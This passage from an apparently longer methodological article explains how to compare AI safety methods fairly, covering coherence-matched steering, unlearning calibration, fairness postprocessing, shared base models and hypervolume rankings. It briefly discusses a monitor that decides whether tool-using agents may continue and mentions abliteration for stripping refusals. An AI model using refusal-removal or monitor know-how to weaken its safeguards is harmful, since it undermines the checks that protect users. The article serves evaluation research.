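4. Repeat until the range is narrower than 0.01 or the permitted number of steps runs out.
5. Take the tested coherence values just above and just below the target, and read the trait score off the straight line between them.

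Halving the range ten times shrinks it from 10 to just under 0.01. Each measurement takes 200 new replies per trait, ten for each of 20 questions.

The last step is interpolation. If one strength gives a coherence of 82 and a trait score of 70, and a slightly higher strength gives a coherence of 77 and a trait score of 80, the trait score at a coherence of 80 is 70 + (2 ÷ 5) × 10 = 74. No single run produced that score, but a random mix of the two strengths would reach it on average.

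The search relies on coherence falling steadily as the strength rises. If coherence fell, recovered and fell again, the search would find one crossing and miss the others.

The coherence score is an imperfect guardrail metric for hallucination, one of the three traits. The judge's instructions reserve the top score for answers without hallucinations, so successful steering towards hallucination may lower the score even when the text reads well.

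Heyman and Vandeputte's own method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), varies the strength from one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next. They trained it to imitate what happens inside a model when a prompt asks for the trait. They compared it with steering at a constant strength, and with the prompt itself. The prompt has no strength to adjust, so they matched the other methods to the prompt's coherence as well as to a fixed coherence of 80. These are some of the average trait scores:

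| Method | Qwen2.5-7B at coherence 80 | Qwen2.5-7B at the prompt's coherence | Llama-3.1-8B at coherence 80 | Llama-3.1-8B at the prompt's coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, one layer, difference of averages | 74.8 | 34.8 | 49.8 | 30.2 |
| Constant, one layer, trained to match activations | 73.5 | 50.5 | 87.9 | 51.1 |
| Constant, one layer, trained to match replies | 70.9 | 52.3 | 87.7 | 42.9 |
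| PSR, one layer, trained to match activations | 87.2 | 61.5 | 99.1 | 76.5 |
| Constant, all layers, trained to match activations | 96.1 | 83.6 | 98.9 | 91.3 |
| PSR, all layers, trained to match activations | 96.8 | 83.9 | 99.2 | 96.4 |
| Prompt | – | 71.6 | – | 95.7 |

Varying the steering strength clearly helps when steering at one layer. When steering at all layers, it makes little difference on Qwen, and constant steering was slightly better at both limits on a third model, Llama-3.2-3B.

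Heyman and Vandeputte did not match coherence in every test. On a benchmark of formatting instructions, they fixed the strength at 1 because an earlier method in that comparison computes its own strength from each input. On Gemma-2-9B, one version of PSR followed 71.9% of the instructions with a coherence of 82.3, and another followed 71.3% with a coherence of 95.1. The first version led by 0.6 points, but its coherence was almost 13 points lower, and comparing the two at equal coherence could easily reverse their order.

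### How the limit can decide the winner

On Qwen, the ranking of the three constant one-layer methods depends on the coherence limit. At a coherence of 80, the difference of averages comes first and training on replies comes last. At the prompt's coherence, the order reverses, and the difference of averages trails by more than 15 points. All the steering methods score lower at the prompt's coherence, so it is presumably the stricter limit. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference of averages comes last at both limits.

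Trade-off curves can cross, as those of filters A and C do. If a researcher reported only the results at a coherence of 80, an operator who needed more coherent text would choose the filter that is the worst of the three at that higher coherence.

A loose limit can also hide differences between methods. On Llama-3.1-8B at a coherence of 80, the three best methods in the table score between 98.9 and 99.2 out of 100, so this limit is nearly useless for choosing among them. At the stricter limit set by the prompt's coherence, the same three range from 76.5 to 96.4.

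The limit should therefore come from the intended use. When researchers don't know the use, comparing methods at several limits is much better than comparing them at one, and it takes little extra work if they already have the sweep.

### Mixing parameters after unlearning

Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove what a model learned from particular data, such as private records, without damaging the rest of what it learned. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced Unlearning with Control (UWC), a way to match unlearning methods after training.

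Their metric is extraction strength (ES). For an answer of |y| tokens, let k be the smallest number of opening tokens that the model needs before it reproduces the rest exactly. Then

ES = 1 − k/|y|.

If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to reproduce the rest, its ES is 0.75. ES is the safety metric on the data to be forgotten, where it should be low, and the guardrail metric (retention) on other data, where it should stay high. Wang and colleagues chose ES from five candidates because its values before and after an attack were the most consistently correlated across four kinds of attack on unlearned models.

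To calibrate a model, they average its parameters before unlearning, θ_ref, with its parameters after unlearning, θ:

θ_mix = (1 − α)θ_ref + αθ.

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fully unlearned one. They choose the largest α that keeps retention above a share τ of its original value. Retention falls roughly steadily as α rises, so they can find this α with a binary search between 0 and 1. They used τ = 0.95 for the small model Phi-1.5 and τ = 0.90 for Llama-2-7B.

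Wang and colleagues chose mixing over changing the settings of the unlearning run because results varied erratically with those settings and each new value required another run. Mixing needs only the two sets of parameters and some evaluation.

They tested six unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The models first learn all the authors and then have to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Two of the methods are gradient ascent (GA), which trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which does the same but pushes less and less as an answer becomes improbable. With Llama-2-7B and 5% of the data to forget, the results were:

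| Model | Retention (higher is better) | ES on data to forget (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.828 | 0.774 |
| GA, as trained | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| NPO, as trained | 0.499 | 0.089 |
| GA, calibrated | 0.778 | 0.703 |
| NPO, calibrated | 0.721 | 0.110 |

As trained, neither method dominates the other. GA forgets everything, including what it should keep. After calibration, GA forgets almost nothing, while NPO forgets most of what it should. Wang and colleagues conclude that NPO is better overall in this case.

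Calibrated GA's retention is 0.057 higher than calibrated NPO's, so the match is not exact, and neither model dominates the other. At τ = 0.6, GA still had an ES of 0.158 on the data to forget, even though its retention had fallen to 0.473. If GA never forgets better when it retains more, its ES at NPO's retention of 0.721 must be at least 0.158, which is worse than NPO's 0.110. Interpolating between GA's two points gives an ES of about 0.60 at that retention.

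The comparison became decidable in the other cases too, but NPO didn't win them all. Wang and colleagues measured ES on the original wording and on paraphrases:

| Model and share to forget | GA, original wording | NPO, original wording | GA, paraphrases | NPO, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, 1% | 0.375 | 0.126 | 0.155 | 0.070 |
| Phi-1.5, 5% | 0.296 | 0.377 | 0.235 | 0.151 |
| Phi-1.5, 10% | 0.249 | 0.350 | 0.162 | 0.128 |
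| Llama-2-7B, 1% | 0.133 | 0.254 | 0.023 | 0.170 |
| Llama-2-7B, 5% | 0.703 | 0.110 | 0.477 | 0.278 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10% | 0.492 | 0.370 | 0.242 | 0.124 |

GA and NPO each do better in three cases on the original wording, but NPO does better in five of six on paraphrases. Wang and colleagues suspect that GA mostly suppresses the exact sentences it trained on. For Llama at 5%, the model had an ES of 0.413 on the paraphrases to forget before unlearning. GA with calibration did worse than that, so the largest permitted α is evidently not always the best.

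### How well the calibration works

Each calibrated model should keep at least a share τ of its original retention score. With τ = 0.90, the limit for Llama-2-7B is 0.90 × 0.828 = 0.745, but with 5% to forget, four of the six methods score below it, the lowest at 0.711. Across both models and all three forget percentages, 13 of the 36 retention scores on the original wording are below the limit.

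The shortfalls may arise partly because the search algorithm, as Wang and colleagues wrote it down, returns the last α it tried, whether or not that α passed the test. Returning the last α that passed would guarantee that the limit is met on the questions used for the search. With enough steps, the last α tried and the last α that passed would be almost identical, so this explains shortfalls of three points only if the search was short or retention changes abruptly near the limit.

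Wang and colleagues also varied τ, and they write that the ranking of methods stays the same. For GA and NPO on Llama-2-7B, their own numbers contradict this:

| τ | GA retention | GA, ES on data to forget | NPO retention | NPO, ES on data to forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.346 | 0.122 | 0.538 | 0.189 |
| 0.6 | 0.473 | 0.158 | 0.644 | 0.281 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.701 | 0.721 | 0.116 |

GA has the lower ES at the two loose limits and NPO at the strict one. This may not be another crossing, because NPO's point at τ = 0.9 dominates its other two points and also satisfies the looser limits. If all three rows describe the same trained model, V(g) for NPO is at most 0.116 at every limit, and NPO has the lower ES throughout, though only by 0.006 at τ = 0.4. The rows may instead come from models with different training settings. In either case, the order at the loose limits is unreliable.

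A calibrated score measures the unlearning method combined with mixing. Without mixing, GA has a retention of zero, and nobody would deploy it. Wang and colleagues also suggest mixing as a practical technique, so the score is relevant to an operator who is willing to mix. But some methods may make changes that work poorly when the parameters are averaged with the original model's. Those methods would score lower under UWC even if another form of adjustment suited them well.

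Matching methods at a guardrail value also leaves their training settings free to vary. Wang and colleagues ran NPO with a penalty for changing the model's answers on other data, and they tuned the penalty's weight, λ. With λ = 1, calibrated NPO had a retention of 0.784 and an ES of 0.606 on the data to forget. It still dominates GA, but by only about 0.10 in ES. Most of the 0.59 gap at λ = 20 therefore depends on the penalty, which plain GA lacks.

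Wang and colleagues also tested GA with the same kind of penalty, under the name KL. At its recommended weight, calibrated KL has the same retention as calibrated NPO, 0.7207, and an ES of 0.095 against NPO's 0.110. This is the closest match in the table, and it shows GA doing slightly better than NPO when both have this kind of penalty. The small difference could be noise, but it doesn't support the view that NPO beat GA because of how it forgets.

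### When one point already dominates

A researcher can sometimes skip the calibration. Suppose method 1 has an operating point (f₁, a₁) that dominates method 2's point (f₂, a₂), so that f₁ ≤ f₂ and a₁ ≤ a₂, and suppose loosening method 2 never lowers its ASR. Then for any limit f₁ ≤ g < f₂, method 1 does at least as well as method 2, because method 1 can reach an ASR of a₁ or lower and method 2 can't get below a₂. The same is true at g = f₂ unless method 2 has an unmeasured setting with the same FRR and a lower ASR. For limits below f₁ or above f₂, either method may be better.

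In *GRU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce gradient rectified unlearning, which checks whether each training step would damage performance on the data to keep and, if so, removes the conflicting part of the step. They report that adding it to five existing unlearning methods improved both forgetting and retention on TOFU. With Llama-2-7B and 5% of the data to forget, it raised the forgetting score of gradient ascent (GA) from −16.93 to −3.52, where 0 means that a statistical test finds no difference from a model never trained on those data.

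The argument's assumption fails for this forgetting score, because too much unlearning also makes a model different from one that never saw the data. The same tests include an older method that works out how the model's parameters would change if it learned the unwanted data, then subtracts that change. On Phi-1.5, with 5% of the data to forget, this method worsened the forgetting score from −28.84 to −46.18 and cut general performance from 0.52 to zero, so the untouched model was better on both metrics. A gentler version would have been very unlikely to do worse on either.

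Plain GA also scored zero on general performance with Llama in these tests. Some of GRU's large improvement over GA may therefore come from GA running too far, which stopping earlier or mixing parameters could also have corrected. A sweep of GA would show how much of the improvement this explains. A fair baseline for GRU is the most forgetting that GA can achieve at the same retention, even though Wang and colleagues are right that UWC restores retention only by giving up some forgetting.

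A second problem with every matched comparison is that the methods match only on the metric the researcher measured. In unlearning, the data for measuring retention are usually close to the data to forget (in TOFU, other invented authors), while the aim is to preserve everything else the model can do. Two methods with equal retention on TOFU may differ widely on, say, science questions.

### A combined score is not a match

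Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained a monitor for AI agents that carry out long tasks with tools. Before each action, the monitor reads the task and the history and decides whether the agent should continue, ask the user, or stop. They report that a version with 4 billion parameters has a Youden's J of 53.0 over five benchmarks, compared with 46.2 for the open-source competition. They also claim the best trade-off between safety and usefulness among open guards.

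Youden's J is the share of unsafe cases that a monitor catches minus the share of safe cases that it flags, here in percentage points. It accounts for both errors, so it is clearly better than reporting catches alone. But one monitor's J of 53 could mean 83% caught with 30% false alarms, and another's J of 46.2 could mean 51.2% caught with 5% false alarms. In this invented example, neither monitor dominates the other, and an operator who can tolerate only 5% false alarms still doesn't know which to choose.

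For a matched comparison, the researcher would adjust one monitor until its false alarm rate equals the other's, then compare the share of steps needing intervention that each catches. StepSafe's three verdicts already offer two operating points, because one can count only "stop" as an intervention or count "ask" as well. The probability that the model gives to "continue" could serve as a finer score, with a threshold set as for any filter. In training, Gu and colleagues give safe steps and steps that need intervention equal total weight. A different split would probably make the monitor more or less cautious, but would require training the monitor again.

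The researcher also needs to adjust the rival method's threshold, if it has one. If only the new method is adjustable, the researcher can match it to the rival's false alarm rate, and the result then holds at that one rate. If the rival is also adjustable but the researcher leaves it at its default threshold, the comparison doesn't show whether the rival might do better at other limits.

### When a method cannot meet the limit

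If an operator can switch off an add-on defence, it can meet any limit that the undefended model meets, so its V(g) is at worst the undefended ASR. At an FRR limit of 35%, four of the five guards in the previous section had a V(g) equal to the undefended ASR. Reporting that value is more useful than leaving those guards out of the table.

If the undefended model is over the limit, as InternVL3 was in those experiments, the limit has to be relative, for example five points above the undefended FRR. UWC's τ is a relative limit. It works well when all the methods start from the same base model.

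Some methods with no setting to loosen, such as a fixed safety prompt, will fail to meet the limit. Evaluators need a rule for ranking these methods unless they accept randomly mixing each one with the undefended model. Safety Gym, a 2019 set of simulated tasks for training agents under a limit on unsafe events, ranks every agent that meets the limit above every agent that does not.

That rule is sensible if the limit is a real requirement, such as a legal one, but it is harsh on near misses. In Wang and colleagues' UWC results for Llama-2-7B at 5%, a limit of 0.745 leaves only two methods in the leading group. Training the model to answer "I don't know" would rank first, with an ES of 0.550 on the data to forget, and GA would rank second, with 0.703. KL and NPO, with 0.095 and 0.110, would rank behind both because their retention is 0.024 too low. Sampling error alone can move a method across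 such a limit. Before applying the rule, a researcher should loosen each adjustable method until it passes, which for KL and NPO would mean using a slightly smaller α.

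## Removing differences between base models

Comparing two methods at the same guardrail value doesn't remove differences between their base models. Suppose method 1 lowers the ASR of base model P from 30% to 15% at an FRR of 5%, and method 2 lowers the ASR of base model Q from 60% to 20% at the same FRR. Method 1 ends with an ASR five points lower, but P started with half of Q's ASR. If both methods were applied to P, method 2 might well reach the lower ASR. Comparing whole trade-off curves has the same problem, because P's lower starting ASR may explain why method 1's whole curve is better.

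*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) shows that a base model's advantage can last through later training. The researchers applied the same safety training (GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning), with the same 5,000 prompts, to two versions each of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. One version was the ordinary base model, and the other had already had some safety training. At both sizes, the version with earlier safety training ended up safer and more useful. The researchers were testing the effect of that earlier training, so the difference was their result. But if one team had published results for GRPO on the version with earlier safety training, and another team had published results for a rival method on the ordinary one, readers would probably have credited GRPO with the difference.

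Research on fairness in machine learning had the same problem for years. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) presents a way to remove it after training.

### Equal error rates between groups

Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applicants by how likely they are to repay, and approves everyone above a threshold. The lender will reject some people who would have repaid and approve some who default, and these errors may be much more common in one group than in another. Error-rate parity requires every group to have the same approval rate among applicants who would repay, and the same approval rate among those who would default. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced this criterion as equalized odds. It doesn't require equal approval rates overall, and a perfect predictor always satisfies it.

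Write Y = 1 for a person who would repay, Ŷ = 1 for an approval, and S for the group. The violation is the largest gap between any two groups a and b, for either outcome y:

c = max ( P[Ŷ = 1 | S = a, Y = y] − P[Ŷ = 1 | S = b, Y = y] ).

Exact parity means c = 0. The relaxed constraint allows c ≤ r, where r is the slack. If a lender approves 80% of reliable applicants in one group and 70% in the other, and 12% and 9% of unreliable applicants, respectively, then c is 0.10. This satisfies the constraint when r is 0.10 but not when r is 0.05. Here c serves as the safety metric and accuracy as the guardrail metric.

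Postprocessing leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own threshold. For a chosen r, it picks the thresholds that minimise the loss from errors while keeping c within r. Exact parity requires all the groups to be at the same point on an ROC plot, but their curves may not meet anywhere useful. Hardt and colleagues therefore let the lender choose at random between two thresholds, so that a group can also be at a point below its curve. This can reduce accuracy for every group but one. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, a slack of 0.05 is enough to make the random choices unnecessary.

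Before Cruz and Hardt's study, researchers usually set postprocessing to exact parity and compared it with methods that reached parity only approximately. Those methods looked more accurate partly because their constraint was looser. Cruz and Hardt wrote the relaxed problem as a linear programme, which standard software usually solves in seconds, so they could run postprocessing at any slack another method had reached. This matches the methods on c, but their base models still differ.

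### Undoing the constraint

Unprocessing is the same optimisation with no constraint. It keeps the scores of a model trained to be fair and picks the group thresholds that give the fewest errors, however large c becomes. This gives every fair model an unconstrained counterpart, and researchers can compare these counterparts on accuracy alone.

Cruz and Hardt show the procedure on two models, A and B, that predict income from US census data. They chose A for its accuracy and B for its average of accuracy and fairness. A is more accurate and B has the smaller violation, so neither dominates the other. The comparison then takes three steps:

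1. Unprocess both models. A had no fairness constraint, so it hardly changes. B becomes more accurate and less fair.
2. Compare the two on accuracy. A is still ahead, so A has the better scores.
3. Postprocess both models at a range of slacks. A's curve is ahead of B's at every level of fairness.

B was fairer than A only because of where training had placed it on its trade-off curve. A could have matched B's fairness with higher accuracy.

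A barely changes in step 1 because ordinary training tends to produce scores that mean the same thing in every group, so a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of repayment in each. Cruz and Hardt prove that the best threshold is then the same for all groups. It equals the cost of a wrong approval divided by the combined cost of a wrong approval and a wrong rejection. If a wrong approval costs four times as much as a wrong rejection, the threshold is 0.8.

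### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt used four standard models: gradient boosting machines (which add up many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They combined these with five fairness methods, two that change the data before training and three that change the training itself. Not every combination works, so there were 20 setups in total, including the four models without a fairness method. They trained each setup with 50 random configurations, which gives 1,000 models per dataset.

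Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each. They ran each task with four racial groups and again with two, and added a smaller medical survey, for a total of 11 scenarios and 11,000 models. They trained on 60% of the census data. On a 20% validation set, they unprocessed all 1,000 models in each scenario, picked the most accurate one, and computed its group thresholds for slacks in steps of 0.01. They measured everything on the remaining 20%.

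Without considering fairness, Cruz and Hardt chose a single model to postprocess. In all 11 scenarios, its postprocessed versions matched or dominated every other model at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals.

Some scenarios are much weaker evidence than others. The medical survey has only about 49,000 rows, and its intervals are so wide that a match there means little. With two groups, the most accurate model already had a violation below 0.01 on two of the tasks, leaving almost nothing for any method to correct. Postprocessing also had 1,000 models to choose from, while each rival pairing had 50 tries. A's lead over B when both are postprocessed doesn't depend on this difference.

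Fairness training can still be useful. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt think these methods helped by finding better scores, and they suggest extra computing as one possible reason. Grid search, which produced the most accurate model on one task, takes ten to a hundred times as long to train as a plain gradient boosting machine.

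### Why good scores are enough, and when they fail

Hardt and colleagues had already proved that postprocessing is optimal when each person's score is the exact probability of repayment given their features and group. Any other classifier, however it was trained, can be converted into a rule that depends only on score and group by replacing each applicant's features with those of a randomly chosen person with the same score and group before running the classifier. Once the exact score and group are known, the features provide no further information about repayment, so the replacement changes neither the accuracy nor the error rates in any group. Postprocessing can therefore match any fair classifier, for every value of the slack.

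Real scores are only approximate. For exact parity, Hardt and colleagues show that the expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most 2√2 × d, where d is the largest difference between the share of people whose real score is above a threshold and the share whose perfect score is, across all thresholds, groups and outcomes. If d is 0.01, postprocessing loses at most 2.8 percentage points of accuracy. The bound is loose, and nobody knows d for a real dataset, so the theorem made Cruz and Hardt's result likely but didn't prove it.

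Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, give an example where postprocessing fails badly. In one numerical version of it, half of all people have a positive outcome. Everyone belongs to group 0 or group 1 and has one feature, also 0 or 1. The group matches the outcome for 95% of people and the feature matches it for 90%, with independent errors.

A yes-or-no model trained to minimize errors will output yes for everyone in group 1 and no for everyone in group 0. It is 95% accurate, but its violation is 1, the worst possible value. Postprocessing uses only the group and the decision, which are identical here, so it can reach parity only by treating everyone alike, at 50% accuracy. A classifier that used only the feature would satisfy parity with 90% accuracy.

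Unprocessing wouldn't expose the problem. In group 1, about 68% of people whose feature is 0 still have a positive outcome, so the best unconstrained thresholds for the feature-based classifier also accept all of group 1 and reject all of group 0. Both models are 95% accurate after unprocessing, but under exact parity one is 50% accurate and the other 90%.

The failure goes away if the model outputs probabilities. The two possible scores are then 99.4% and 67.9% in group 1, and 32.1% and 0.6% in group 0. A threshold of 90% for group 1 and 10% for group 0 recovers the feature-based classifier. But Woodworth and colleagues also show that probabilities don't help when the model is too limited. For example, a linear model with a tight cap on its weights puts all the weight it is allowed on the group and ignores the feature. They recommend applying the constraint during training and then correcting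 the result.

Cruz and Hardt saw no such failure in their data. They think gradient boosting on large tables probably gets close to perfect scores. They did not test models on images or text, where scores may be further from perfect.

Later work mostly agrees with Cruz and Hardt. In *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025), an adjustment made after training almost exactly matched methods that work during training. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained models on synthetic tabular data generated with privacy protection, and found that postprocessing corrected bias most strongly at a given level of usefulness. However, one of the three postprocessing methods it discusses gave uneven results, so not every such method has this advantage. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, adopted their code as its only postprocessing method.

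There is less evidence outside tabular data. *OxonFair* (2024) cites a medical-imaging benchmark by Zong and colleagues in which fairness training didn't significantly improve on ordinary training. That finding is consistent with Cruz and Hardt's result, but the benchmark doesn't test group thresholds. Group thresholds also require the operator to know each person's group. When the operator doesn't, *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) trains a second predictor to estimate it. The paper uses the same base predictor for all the postprocessing methods, and its tests include a language model that predicts people's jobs from their biographies.

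### Language models have no exact inverse

Unprocessing is possible because a classifier's decisions come from scores, and anyone with the scores can reset the thresholds. An operator can likewise undo a filter by switching it off. But safety training changes the model's parameters, and nobody has a procedure that turns a safety-trained model into the best unconstrained model it could have been. Abliteration, which removes a released model's built-in refusals, is a rough substitute that isn't guaranteed to recover the model as it was before safety training.

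Researchers have to remove differences between base models before training. They can start every method from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters) and give each method equal data and compute. They can also repeat the comparison on several base models and report how each one scores without any safety method.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAI's earlier safety training, which rewarded correct refusals, with a new method that rewards answers that are both safe and helpful. It compares them on two pairs of models, only one of which shared a base. The models in that controlled pair had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. The other pair was o3, which had the earlier training, and GPT-5, which had the new training. Those two models also differed in architecture and data.

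In the controlled pair, human reviewers rated 90% of answers safe with the new training and 87% with the old. Between the products, they rated 90% safe for GPT-5 and 85% for o3. The share of clearly unsafe answers fell by 33% in the controlled pair and by 50% between the products. The two comparisons differed more on 620 prompts about biological risks, which an automatic grader scored. The controlled models were equally safe on these prompts, but GPT-5 was much safer than o3. A reader who saw only the product comparison would credit the new training with a gain in biological safety that the controlled pair doesn't show.

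Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn the new behaviour especially well. That may be true, but GPT-5 could also be safer for unrelated reasons. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require testing a version of GPT-5 with the old refusal training.

### One starting point, three base models

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, follow nearly all of this advice. They compared standard direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Plaut also used, with their own version, Staged-Competence. It presents the pairs of safe and unsafe answers from easy to hard in three stages, and each stage limits how far the model may move from where the previous stage ended. All methods started from the same abliterated copies of three models and trained on the same pairs. These are the shares of harmful answers, averaged over three test sets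 and, for the trained models, three training runs:

| Base model | Before training | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.2% | 22.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.7% | 38.1% | 13.3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 73.9% | 10.3% | 2.6% |

Staged-Competence does better on every base model, lowering the average over the three from 23.5% to 9.9%. But standard DPO on Yi, at 10.3%, does better than Staged-Competence on either of the other two models. Two teams that each tested one method, on different base models, could therefore have published the opposite ranking.

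Reporting the change from the base model doesn't fully solve this. Standard DPO on Yi reduces harmful answers by 64 points and Staged-Competence on Llama by 78, which favours Staged-Competence. The proportional reductions are 86% and 85% respectively, which very slightly favours standard DPO. The untreated scores are still worth reporting because they show how much room each method had to improve, but only a comparison on the same base model avoids the choice between absolute and proportional reductions.

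A comparison needs several base models because the gain varies so much between them. It was about 8 points on Llama and Yi and 25 on Qwen. In single runs on three sizes of Qwen3, it grew from 1.6 points with 1.7 billion parameters to 29 with 8 billion. Kumar and colleagues also tested the ordinary released models, which already gave few harmful answers, and Staged-Competence left their safety unchanged or improved it slightly. A developer who starts from a released model should expect that smaller benefit.

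Every method had the same number of training steps, except that Staged-Competence had fewer on Yi, so extra steps can't explain its lead. The count excludes sorting the pairs by difficulty, which requires the base model to answer every prompt first. The guardrail values were close but not equal. False refusals stayed near zero, and accuracy on two general tests differed from standard DPO's by up to about three points. Each method ran at only one strength of DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the study compares operating points on a shared base model rather than whole curves.

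Training methods on equal data can matter as much as training them for equal steps. *ThinkSafe* (2026) first compared its safety training for reasoning models with rivals in their original configurations, which used different numbers of examples. The researchers then retrained SafePath, the rival with the smallest training set, on ThinkSafe's prompts. Its average harm rate was still 11.5%, against 4.5% for ThinkSafe, so the smaller training set doesn't explain SafePath's weaker result.

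Models from different developers have no shared checkpoint. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) addresses the equivalent problem in capability tests, where some models have had more practice at the type of question. It gives every model the same kind of preparation on the task before testing, and the models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks then agree much more closely. This would be harder to do for safety, because preparing every model on harmful requests would itself be safety training and could hide the differences the researcher wants to measure.

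## Hypervolume and other single-number summaries of a curve

Two methods tested on the same base model can still have trade-off curves that cross, as those of filters A and C do, and then neither method is better overall. Researchers who need a ranking anyway often reduce each curve to one number. A common choice is the hypervolume, which comes from research on optimising several goals at once. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define it as the size of the region that a set of points S weakly dominates, up to a reference point r:

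H(S) = Λ({q : p ≤ q for some p in S, and q ≤ r}).

Here q is any possible outcome and Λ measures size (area for two metrics, volume for three). A larger hypervolume is better. With FRR and ASR as the two metrics, the region is a union of rectangles, each with an operating point and the reference point at opposite corners.

### Adding up the rectangles

For two metrics the calculation takes four steps:

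1. Discard every operating point that is worse than the reference point on either metric, and every point that another point dominates.
2. Sort the remaining points by FRR, lowest first.
3. For each point, multiply the gap between its FRR and the next point's FRR by the gap between its ASR and the reference ASR. For the last point, use the reference FRR as the next FRR.
4. Add the products.

In symbols, with n points and the reference FRR written as fₙ₊₁,

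H = Σᵢ (fᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ)(a_ref − aᵢ).

For the three invented filters, 60% is a natural reference ASR because it is the ASR with no filter. Take 25% as the reference FRR. Filter A's first product is then (5 − 2) × (60 − 40) = 60, and the rest follow in the same way:

| Filter | FRR 2–5% | FRR 5–10% | FRR 10–20% | FRR 20–25% | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 175 | 450 | 260 | 945 |
| B | 30 | 125 | 380 | 240 | 775 |
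| C | 120 | 210 | 430 | 220 | 980 |

C comes first, A second and B last.

At any FRR limit g, a filter lowers the ASR by 60 − V(g), where V(g) is the lowest ASR among its measured settings within the limit. The hypervolume adds up this reduction over all limits from 0% to 25%. Dividing it by 25 gives the average reduction in these matched comparisons, which is 37.8 points for A, 31.0 for B and 39.2 for C. The ranking therefore treats every limit up to 25% as equally important and ignores every limit above it. Someone with a different view of which limits matter should use a different reference point.

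With three metrics, a program can compute the volume by cutting it into slices and adding up each slice's area times its thickness. Computation time grows quickly with the number of metrics, but comparisons of safety methods rarely use more than three.

### What a dominating curve is guaranteed

A set of points that dominates another never has a lower hypervolume, because every outcome dominated by the worse set is also dominated by the better one, so the better set's region contains the other's. If the improvement lies within the region bounded by the reference point, the better set scores strictly higher. This property is called Pareto compliance, and it guarantees that A scores above B when both have the same four FRRs. It doesn't determine how A and C rank, since neither dominates the other.

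Researchers disagree about which other indicators have the property:

- Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen (2018), in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, call hypervolume the only common indicator that is strictly compliant. Guerreiro and colleagues likewise reserve the property for hypervolume and its variants.
- Egele, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Uniform Normalization and Bounded Objectives*, add a second indicator, IGD+, which averages how far a set falls short of a list of target points.
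- Schäpermeier and Kerschke (2024), in *Reinvestigating the R2 Indicator Achieving Pareto Compliance by Integration*, classify IGD+ as only weakly compliant, meaning that a better set never scores worse but may score the same. They also show that a revised form of a third indicator, R2, is fully compliant for two metrics.

An example supports Schäpermeier and Kerschke on IGD+. Suppose the only target is an FRR of 5% and an ASR of 10%. A filter with an FRR of 4% and an ASR of 30% falls short by 20 points, all in ASR. A second filter with an FRR of 3% and the same ASR dominates the first but also falls short by 20 points, because IGD+ doesn't count how far a filter beats the target's FRR. Such ties are less likely with more targets.

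R2 needs an ideal point instead of a bad one. For error rates this is easy to choose, since 0% on both is the best possible. R2 imagines operators who give FRR a weight w between 0 and 1 and ASR the weight 1 − w. Each operator judges a setting by the larger of its two weighted errors and picks the setting where that is smallest. The indicator averages the result over all w:

R2(S) = ∫₀¹ min over (f, a) in S of max(wf, (1 − w)a) dw.

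Researchers usually approximate the integral with a finite list of weights, which can miss an improvement that falls between two weights. Schäpermeier and Kerschke restore full compliance by computing the integral exactly. The exact values for the three filters, where lower is better, are 6.19 for A, 8.06 for B and 8.35 for C. A beats B, as full compliance requires, but C ranks last, whereas it ranked first by hypervolume. Two fully compliant indicators can therefore give opposite ranks to a curve that crosses others.

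### Moving the reference point

Raising the reference FRR from 25% to 100%, which may look more neutral because no FRR can be higher, changes the hypervolumes to 4,845 for A, 4,375 for B and 4,280 for C. A moves ahead of C, and so does B, even though A dominates B.

The reason is the long strip between the strictest setting and the reference point. For A, its area is 80 × 52 = 4,160, or 86% of the total, so the score depends mostly on the ASR at a single setting. Schäpermeier and Kerschke warn that a distant reference point favours the ends of a front in this way, and note that a close one leaves out solutions beyond it. Here A overtakes C once the reference FRR exceeds 29.4%, and B overtakes C above 76.25%.

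The reference ASR makes less difference in this example. All three filters start at an FRR of 2%, so raising the reference ASR above 60% adds the same area to each. But lowering it to 20% leaves A with an area of 110 and C with 60, because most of C's lead came from settings with an ASR close to 20%, which now add almost no area.

### Changing the axis

A researcher might also keep the reference FRR at 100% but measure FRR on a logarithmic axis, because going from 1% to 2% false refusals doubles the number of users affected, just as going from 10% to 20% does. Replacing each FRR with its base-10 logarithm gives hypervolumes of 72.3 for C, 68.4 for A and 56.5 for B. C is ahead again because the logarithm stretches the low FRRs, where C does well, and shrinks the strip from 20% to 100%.

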